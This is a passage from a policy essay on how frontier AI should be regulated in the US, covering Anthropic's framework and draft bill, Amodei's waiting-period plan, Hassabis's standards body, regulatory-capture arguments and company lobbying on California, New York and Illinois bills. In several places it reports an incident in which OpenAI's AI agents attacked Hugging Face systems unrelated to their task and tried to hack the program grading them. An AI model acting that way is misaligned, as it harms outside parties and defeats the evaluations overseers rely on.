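This is weaker than the comparison with aviation implies. An airline has to wait for the FAA to certify a new design, but under this version of the framework a developer could release a model without waiting for the agency's approval. Hassabis's plan would eventually be stricter, requiring a model to pass before release. One of Anthropic's optional safeguards would also stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. If lawmakers adopted it, the government could block a dangerous model only if the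 developer or a private evaluator had found the danger first, or if somebody had broken the procedural rules.

Anthropic wrote in a company post with the same title as Amodei's essay that federal preemption of state law should be "surgical". The company would leave states free to legislate until Congress passed a law at least as demanding as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, federal law would displace state law only on specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks and licensing evaluators. A company that followed the federal rules could still lose a lawsuit under state law.

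The company's draft bill, which Politico published in October after Anthropic had circulated it to members of Congress, was less careful. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), which relays Politico's report, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The FAA doesn't have to show that a crash is imminent before it refuses to certify an aircraft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

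Anthropic promised to revise its leaked draft bill after the backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In early December, Amodei conceded that the draft's preemption clauses were too broad and wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*). He also said that he had not read the text himself and that his staff had written it after requests from congressional offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

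### The November plan

By the autumn Amodei no longer thought controlling releases was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he gave two reasons. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

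Both dangers can arise without a public release. A company can use a new model in its own research for months before selling it, and a test shortly before the sale would come too late to prevent any harm from that work. Hassabis's plan has the same problem, because his Standards Body would receive models up to 30 days before release.

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out on November 30 and outlined a law that would also cover training and internal use. He still rejected a general pause, which he considers infeasible and likely to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five parts of the plan:

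1. A company would assess the risks every time it started to train a frontier model or to use one internally.
2. Government agencies, or private organizations that they license, would test frontier models. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a release and could also block training or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees.
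4. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that under the last of these, a model above certain capability thresholds could not go ahead unless safety and security had improved to match. The third borrows from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

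The newest idea is a waiting period between training a model and using it to develop the next one. Without this wait, a company that trains a model much better at AI research than its last could put it to work on a successor the same day, and that successor could do the same for the model after it. Each round may be faster than the one before, leaving people less and less time to check the models. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Even if training took no time, that would allow only about four to six rounds a year.

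Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which by the same arithmetic would allow 26. During the wait, it won't use the new model for research on making future models more capable, but can still use it for safety and security work. It has also delayed the start of training on its next model from November to January.

A legal waiting period would need a good definition of "significantly greater" capabilities. Otherwise, a company could release a series of slightly better models to its own researchers without any of them triggering the wait. A regulator that saw only finished products would struggle to notice this, so the waiting period probably depends on the evaluators inside the company.

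### Why the power should be public

The plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), and David Sacks called it regulatory capture. But people outside the company have also argued that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, makes that case in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, where he focuses on how to get AI labs to make decisions in the public interest. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and former Meta executive Nick Clegg criticized it at a conference in Amsterdam, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

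The general argument for public power goes something like this:

1. Companies that are racing each other can't be trusted to restrain themselves.
2. If a company gives outsiders access voluntarily, it can take the access away.
3. Only a public body answers to voters.
4. Therefore, a public body should have the power to stop a dangerous model, and should have it from the first day.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that self-regulation isn't enough, even in his own industry. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk even if all the others behave well. Anthropic's own waiting period is decent evidence for this. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be right for everyone, but Anthropic chose 14 when it had to act alone. He says even a short wait helps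 and Anthropic may lengthen it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf doesn't think Amodei should set the pace, even if he is sincere. This is a reason to be suspicious of a regulator designed by Anthropic, but a stronger reason not to leave the decision to the companies.

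The worry about voluntary access also applies to Anthropic. The company agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei has committed it to giving embedded evaluators continuing access, but no federal law requires the company to keep doing either. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the measures that Anthropic announced in November, including the 14-day wait, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. That is reasonable for a company trying something new, but an evaluator who depends on the company's permission may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings.

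These two points show that the rules should be compulsory, but not that a government agency should run the system, because Thomas's SRO would also have compulsory membership and a legal right to examine its members. They count mainly against Hassabis's voluntary first stage and against private bodies with no government supervisor.

The case for an agency over a supervised self-regulatory organization rests mostly on accountability to voters. FINRA's board appoints its own public members, and voters who dislike its decisions can do little about them. An agency answers to a president and Congress, whom voters can replace. The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, and Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had signaled that they were unhappy about AI.

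A supervised SRO is also accountable to voters, but less directly. If an SRO fails to stop a dangerous model, its supervisor has to notice the failure and then overrule the people who know the model best. An agency that can block a release itself doesn't have to wait for the industry to fail first. That advantage is smaller if the agency can act only on what private evaluators find. Anthropic's framework with all its optional safeguards might give the government less control than Thomas's SRO, whose supervisor could write rules itself and go to court if the SRO did nothing.

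### Staff and speed

A public regulator would have to compete with the companies' salaries to hire people who understand frontier models, as CAISI already does. Amodei also concedes that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions.

His solution is to separate the testing from the power to block. Private organizations could do most of the technical work, and the government would license and inspect them. The agency would need enough experts to recognize a bad evaluation, but not enough to carry out every evaluation itself. The FAA works partly this way, since it leaves much of its certification work to manufacturers such as Boeing. Anthropic would eventually like the government to be able to do full evaluations, which could supplement or replace the private ones.

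But private evaluators would bring back some of the problems of self-regulation. A developer could look for the evaluator that asked the fewest questions, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund. These would be good rules, but Anthropic lists them as things governments "could" do, and the main requirement is only that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator. If the developer chose and paid that evaluator, the evaluator would be in much the same position as the credit-rating agencies that worried Nguyen and colleagues.

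Another common objection to agencies is that they are too slow. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks the government's early measures in 2026 were already at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic has had trouble with fixed rules even in its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei writes that with a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

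But stopping a model is a different task from writing a rule. Anthropic would put the general duties in the statute, have each developer keep its own safety framework up to date, and have the agency review at least once a year which companies the law covers. The agency could then decide about an individual model without writing a new rule. Governments can make such decisions quickly. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released them, though nobody outside the government knew what standard the models had failed.

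The November plan would make it harder for the regulator to decide quickly. Companies start training models or using them internally more often than they release products, so the regulator would have more to review. A slow decision would also cost more, because it could leave expensive computers idle.

### Political control

Frequent decisions about individual companies would give a president many chances to reward friends and punish critics. The usual American remedy was an independent commission, whose members serve fixed terms. Congress allowed the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without citing any of those grounds. After the resulting case, Trump v. Slaughter, the president can dismiss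 the heads of independent agencies at will, as Thomas describes the law.

The decision has little effect on the FAA, Amodei's favorite example, because the agency is part of the Department of Transportation and never had a commission's independence. But under the decision, Congress can't make an AI regulator independent just by giving its leaders fixed terms. The president couldn't dismiss the private board of Thomas's SRO, but could pressure the SRO's government supervisor instead.

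Anthropic would limit the agency's discretion in other ways. The agency might have to go to court for every penalty, with a faster procedure for imminent catastrophes. It would have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike, and a developer could have a judge quickly review its decisions. These safeguards should work fairly well against a president who wanted to punish a particular company.

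These safeguards do much less about a president who wants to protect a developer. If the agency can act only by filing a lawsuit, a friendly administration can decline to file it. The evaluators' published reviews would at least inform the public of the problem. State law would also help, so preemption matters more than it may seem. If federal rules only set a minimum, a state can act when the federal government refuses to, but if they displace state law, the president's choice of regulator may decide whether anyone enforces the rules.

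The interventions of summer 2026 are evidence for both sides. In *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the restrictions on Anthropic's models and the request to OpenAI "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme." Opponents of a public regulator can reasonably say that this is how the government behaves when it has power over releases, since it restricted Anthropic's newest models for 18 days over one reported jailbreak.

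Amodei would reply that the government improvised because it had no proper procedure. In June he asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and under Anthropic's framework the agency could have acted only on one of the four grounds. If Anthropic is right that other companies' models could do the same things as Fable 5, the equal-treatment rule would also have helped Anthropic.

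That reply is fairly persuasive, but it assumes that the new procedure would replace the old powers. The developer obligations in Anthropic's framework would leave the Commerce Department's export controls in place. A president who found the new process too slow could use those controls again, so Congress would have to restrict their use against domestic releases in addition to creating a regulator.

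### Anthropic's part in a private standards body

While Amodei argues for public power, Anthropic is helping Google and OpenAI plan SAFA, a private standards body that, according to Stan, would operate without government oversight. Amodei's essays don't explain Anthropic's role in SAFA, but they suggest how the two positions could fit together. He rejects self-regulation only as a "complete solution", and in September he called for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards, with government support where the law makes cooperation difficult.

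In July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's plan "excellent". He wrote that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards "to feed into policy", Axios reported. On this view, a private body could design the tests and a public regulator could later make them binding.

It therefore matters a great deal which body is set up first. The three companies hope to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A public regulator needs an act of Congress, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Democrats pass. Parthasarathy is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate. But unless enough of them cooperate to override a veto, or Trump changes his mind, SAFA will probably be writing standards well before any public regulator can enforce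 them.

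## The case that such rules protect the companies that propose them

Some critics oppose both a public regulator and an industry body because they think either would mainly protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from competition. David Sacks has made this charge most persistently. He was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. As czar, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". A Washington Examiner opinion piece about companies that "pull the ladder up" behind them quoted the accusation.

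In July Sacks said that Hassabis's plan was better than direct federal regulation, but he opposes Amodei's proposed agency. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval, as drivers do at a department of motor vehicles (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks also wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". When Amodei called for a joint slowdown in September, Sacks told the companies to slow down without government help and to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

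In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg warns that restricting what individuals can use "leads us down the path of centralization". He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same is true of hacking, because defenders could use the same models to repair their systems and would have more computing power than attackers.

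Jensen Huang, who runs the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, complained at a Paris conference in June 2025 that Amodei considered AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied this. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Huang, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each called the White House in September 2026 to oppose a proposed federal oversight body. Daniel Jeffries, a writer and former chief information officer of Stability AI, has made a similar argument on behalf of open-source developers.

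Venture investors make this case on behalf of startups that may not exist yet. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, warned in 2023 of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), two of the firm's policy staff, expect startups and researchers to build mostly on open-source tools, which are cheap and easy to modify. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, Miller says that Anthropic was once a small firm, and that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from small developers than from the established labs.

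### Three claims that critics run together

Critics who talk about regulatory capture may mean that the rules are unnecessary, that the industry will gain control of them later, or that the leading companies write them from the start.

Sacks often argues that the rules are unnecessary. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI "is becoming a panic", and he would rely on product liability and market pressure to discipline developers. Constantin notes that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026. But the EU also has the AI Act, so it uses liability to supplement regulation, not replace it.

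A person can accept the claim about later capture and still want strong rules. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. Its staff accepted gifts from oil companies and rubber-stamped inspection reports. The agency's leniency endangered workers and the public but didn't shut small drillers out of the market. The 17 AI policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried mostly that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, calls the FINRA model "excellent" if the body is transparent and independent. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he also warns of a conflict of interest if the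 government takes a stake in the AI companies, since it would then profit from their success.

Timothy Carney, a columnist at the Washington Examiner, thinks "capture" is the wrong word for the AI giants' influence over regulation. According to the summary of his 2026 article, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, big business doesn't need to capture the regulations because, as their father, it "has custody". An industry can capture a regulator only if the regulator once served somebody else. If the leading labs choose the tests and thresholds before the regulator opens, it will have served them from the start. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* similarly argues that incumbents often write AI rules because lawmakers lack expertise and turn to them for help.

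This is close to George Stigler's original theory that industries seek regulation because it benefits them. It doesn't imply that there should be no regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Sacks and Noah could both object to companies writing their own rules and still disagree about what Congress should do next.

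### How a costly rule can raise profits

Audits cost money and reviews delay products, but a company can still gain from rules that require them if the rules cost its competitors more. Competitors with higher costs have to charge more or sell less. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Unlike selling below cost to ruin a rival, it doesn't require the company to lose money first or the rival to go out of business.

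Suppose two companies, Large and Small, sell similar AI services for $20 a month, and Large has 10 million customers. A new rule requires developers to monitor how customers use their models. Large has already automated most of this work, so the rule costs it $1 per customer each month, compared with $4 for Small.

| Per customer, per month | Before the rule | Rule covers both | Rule covers only Large |
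|---|---|---|---|
| Small's cost | $18 | $22 | $18 |
| Small's price | $20 | $24 | $20 |
| Large's cost | $15 | $16 | $16 |
| Large's price | $20 | $22 | $20 |
| Large's total profit | $50 million | $60 million | $40 million |

Small raises its price by $4 to keep the same margin. Large can then raise its own price by $2 and still be cheaper than Small, in which case customers of both companies pay more. Even after spending $10 million a month on compliance, Large earns $10 million more a month than before if it keeps all its customers, and it comes out ahead as long as it keeps more than about five-sixths of them.

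Large gains only because its price rises by more than its costs. If a competitor outside the rule still charged $20, Large might not be able to raise its price. Exemptions matter so much because a rule that covers only Large lowers its profit by $10 million, as the last column shows.

Many of the costs in the AI proposals are fixed. An audit costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* calls fixed costs "a tax that scales inversely with size". Unlike the costs in the example, an audit doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so Small may leave its price alone. But the bill could force Small to close, or stop a new company from starting. Large would then gain if it picked up enough of the lost business to cover its own audit.

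Such rules can protect the companies that propose them even if those companies are sincere. Andreessen borrowed a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed bars on Sundays, the Baptists because they objected to drinking and the bootleggers because they wanted the customers. A lab's safety researchers and its finance department could likewise support the same audit for different reasons, so proving that Amodei or Hassabis is sincere wouldn't answer the economic argument.

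The theory fits Sacks's complaint about a cartel less well. A slowdown would protect the leading labs only if it also slowed their rivals, who would otherwise have time to catch up. Amodei's September essay asked for government help with talks between companies, which doesn't slow those rivals. His November plan comes closer to doing so, because federal law would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

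### The airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board

Conservative columnist Erick Erickson cites a historical precedent in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He writes that the airlines took control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, "which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier" (a large airline flying the main long-distance routes). He also discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column, with only a few edits from him, which is a good reason to check its facts.

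Congress set up federal airline licensing in 1938. Existing airlines kept their routes, while a newcomer had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service. In 1975 a Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy reported that the Civil Aeronautics Board had received 79 applications to enter the scheduled domestic industry between 1950 and 1974 and had granted none. The Board admitted no new major, or "trunk", airlines, though it did admit smaller regional airlines and charter companies. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas didn't need its permission, and they charged much lower fares on routes of similar length.

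The airline example supports Carney's description better than Erickson's. The airlines' trade association had lobbied for the 1938 law, so the airlines didn't have to take over a hostile regulator.

But the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry for economic reasons, so an established airline could object that a route already had enough flights. Other federal officials dealt with safety. When Congress ended the Board's control over entry in 1978, it still required safety certificates, and a wave of new airlines entered the market anyway. Safety rules for AI could therefore leave much more room for competition than the Board did, since no one has proposed making developers show that the country needs another model.

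A safety test could still keep new companies out of the market if the testers were short of staff. The best-connected companies might be tested first, and a startup with one product could run out of money while it waited. Sacks's comparison with a department of motor vehicles is useful because it draws attention to this risk of delay.

### Whether the rules would reach smaller companies

Critics who say the rules would protect the leading companies must show that the rules would reach smaller competitors and that the leading companies could shape the thresholds. To show that Congress should reject the rules, they must also show that the safety benefit is small, because a rule could make Google richer and still be worth having if it prevented a catastrophe.

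The companies' main reply is that their proposals exempt smaller competitors. Hassabis would leave out models below the frontier, and Anthropic's framework has financial thresholds as well. Kahn reports that after the investor Gavin Baker attacked Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller ones. Amodei said that whether regulation entrenches companies depends on its content, and that he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

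This is a good reply to the simplest version of the charge. In Hassabis's and Anthropic's plans, a company below the threshold doesn't have to do anything, so the leaders would pay and their small competitors wouldn't, as in the last column of the example. Erickson instead treats clearing the threshold as an advantage, writing that under an approval process based on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not".

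The critics' argument is stronger for open-weight models. A startup that builds on Meta's models may never train a large model itself, so no threshold would apply to it. But if the rules stopped Meta from publishing its next model, the startup would lose a free alternative to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Erickson names Meta as the most exposed competitor for roughly this reason. By his figures, Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it can afford as many audits as anyone. But its open-weight models would fail a test that required safeguards no one could remove.

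The exemption may also be temporary. Erickson puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If a standards body fixed its benchmark threshold at the level of today's best models, open models would cross it in about four months. The body could keep raising the threshold, as Hassabis's quarterly revisions would allow, but it would then exempt models with all the capabilities that alarmed officials a few months earlier.

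The companies probably can't promise for long both to leave smaller competitors alone and to deal with every highly dangerous model. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models could have today's hacking abilities and pose much worse biological and nuclear threats. If he is right, a body meant to prevent that harm would have to cover those models, including ones from fairly small developers.

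### Who sets the thresholds, and how much safety the rules buy

The leading labs would have a lot of influence over the thresholds. The body Hassabis proposes would set them itself and write its early tests in consultation with the labs. Thomas supports self-regulation but wouldn't trust an industry body to set the thresholds. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers don't.

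Hassabis's answer is a board with an independent majority and seats for the open-source community. An open-source representative could at least object publicly when a test makes no sense for a published model. But Hassabis hasn't specified how many seats the community would get or who would choose its representatives. One or two members could easily lose every important vote. They would have more protection if the supervisor had to review any threshold they opposed.

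The critics are least convincing when they play down the danger. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Kahn. OpenAI also concluded that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. That makes it hard to dismiss concern as panic. Zuckerberg argues more carefully about biological weapons, pointing out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have. But that may be because few people had the skill, and a capable model could give it to more people.

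Still, a particular rule may not reduce the danger, however serious it is. Pre-release review, for example, would have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack. The critics would do better to question whether each proposed rule would reduce the danger than to deny that the danger exists.

Kahn responds to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Large chains probably comply more easily than family businesses, but he thinks the public is better off with food safety rules than without them. That seems right about restaurants, but frontier AI has only a handful of competitors, so losing even one would hurt competition far more than losing one restaurant would.

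### What the critics stand to gain

The critics also have a lot of money at stake. Without the rules, Meta would avoid restrictions on publishing its models, and it has set up four political committees to fight state AI rules, according to Platformer. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies are training models. Venture investors hold shares in startups that would have to comply if they grew. Duprey notes that Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang had already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure when they called the White House.

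Zuckerberg has also written rules himself. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he shaped the White House Accord, the voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September, and *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he drafted it. Carney's complaint about companies that write their own regulations therefore applies to Meta as well. Zuckerberg also supports some oversight. His August essay proposes that labs let the government use and review partly trained versions of new models, which could happen well before the 30-day review that Hassabis wants.

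Opposing regulation can be a form of capture, because a company can shift policy in its favor by blocking a rule as well as by writing one. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, found that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the narratives most often used to justify capture.

The critics could still be right despite these interests. Whether a threshold covers a startup depends on the text of the law, and whether an audit costs a small company proportionally more depends on the audit. Zuckerberg's potential profit changes neither answer. Under Salop and Scheffman's theory, the companies whose costs would rise most should complain the loudest. Meta's opposition fits that prediction, but it is only weak evidence for the theory because Meta would probably also oppose an expensive rule that treated everyone equally.

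By the same standard, Amodei's and Hassabis's arguments for testing aren't false just because their companies might benefit. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim, such as how dangerous an unreleased model is or whether an open-weight model could ever have adequate safeguards. The leading labs and Meta know more about those questions than almost anyone else, and both have reasons to slant their answers.

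## Do the companies lobby for binding rules or against them?

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. He also asked for independent audits to check compliance. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

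OpenAI was already asking for lighter rules in Europe when Altman first testified. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act, partly through a paper it sent them in September 2022. Earlier drafts of the Act suggested that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 could count as "high-risk", a category with heavy legal duties. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 wasn't high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 dropped the idea and gave the developers of such models a shorter list of duties. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter rules, so it's hard to say how much OpenAI influenced the change.

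These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since Altman could have thought that GPT-3 was far below the level at which a developer should need a licence. But Congress was not close to creating a licensing agency, while the AI Act was about to become law. A company's response to a bill that might pass is better evidence of its position than its support for a hypothetical one.

### California's SB 1047

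SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first serious attempt by an American state to regulate frontier models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed it.

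Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It asked them to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to bar the state from penalizing developers before any harm occurred. The legislature removed the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe. It also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

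Anthropic came much closer to supporting SB 1047 than its main competitors did. But it also got legislators to weaken the state's power to act before a disaster, the kind of power Amodei now wants the federal government to have. His view that it was then too early for good safety rules may explain this. The changes also probably improved the bill's chance of becoming law.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's letter to Newsom

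Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill that relies mainly on disclosure. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an AI company with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also generally report a safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

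On August 11, 2025, while legislators were still working on the bill, OpenAI proposed a different way to comply. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to consider a frontier developer compliant with California's requirements if it did either of two things:

- sign a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI
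- enter into "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, such as CAISI

OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had committed to letting CAISI evaluate its models, so under its own proposal it would have complied with California's law without doing anything new.

The letter doesn't mention SB 53 by name, but a critic who writes as nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, read it as an attempt to get around that bill. The timing makes this reading hard to dispute. A voluntary agreement could have replaced the legal duty like this:

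1. SB 53 requires a developer to report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.
2. The developer signs a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI.
3. California treats the agreement as compliance with its own law.
4. The developer later hides an incident. California can't fine it, because the developer officially complies, and CAISI has no power to fine anyone.

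Lehane's condition was only that a developer enter into an agreement, not that it pass CAISI's tests or even keep cooperating. The EU code would have been a better substitute because the AI Act backs it, but a developer could have chosen the federal agreement instead.

Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could bear more easily. That request is reasonable by itself, but if small developers had been exempt and large ones had been able to comply by signing an agreement, the state's rules would have bound hardly anyone.

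His best argument was that federal agencies, unlike states, can run tests that need classified information. But SB 53 didn't require California to run such tests. A developer can let CAISI check whether its model helps people build biological weapons and still tell California when something goes wrong. OpenAI (2025) also warned of a "patchwork" of state rules, citing about 1,000 bills then before state legislatures. Many of those bills dealt with other uses of AI, such as deepfakes, and an exemption from frontier safety rules would not have affected them.

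SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, included a much narrower version of what OpenAI wanted. California may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer may then follow the federal standard instead. OpenAI welcomed this as a path toward harmonization with the federal government. Legislators had also removed a requirement for outside audits, which technology companies had fought in other bills.

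Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company already published a safety framework, so the law required little change, but the bill could still have failed when Anthropic endorsed it.

A year later, OpenAI asked California to make the same law stricter. The request came a month after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

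Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these requirements could create a "moat" around established companies, but that they might also be necessary. OpenAI had already paid for much of the work, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a new rule would mainly have imposed those costs on others. Still, the request is a real departure from the 2025 letter, because it would add duties to a state law that carries fines. (OpenAI made the request in a LinkedIn post, which takes less effort than getting a bill through the legislature.)

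OpenAI also supports some binding state rules outside frontier safety. In a letter to Newsom a week later, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), it backed a California bill to protect children who use companion chatbots.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill went further than SB 53 because it prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

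Anthropic's Jack Clark criticized the bill that month. He worried that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which would endanger smaller companies. Anthropic took no official position.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, so the state can't penalize a dangerous release as such under the act. Developers must still disclose their safety measures, and they have 72 hours to report incidents, a stricter deadline than California's. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended law and called for federal legislation.

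In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed more openly. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was backing a bill, SB 3444, to limit developers' liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage. A developer would have been protected from liability if it had published safety reports and hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

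The legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in late May, according to CIO Dive. In its June framework, OpenAI cited SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a model for Congress. It also wrote that liability laws "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". SB 3444 wasn't quite a blanket safe harbor, because its protection had conditions. Still, OpenAI's position had changed a lot in two months, at least publicly.

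### Federal preemption

The companies have disagreed most consistently over whether federal law should displace state law, and what should replace it. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state rules on frontier safety. Google also asked for federal preemption that month. OpenAI's letter to Newsom applied its White House proposal to California alone.

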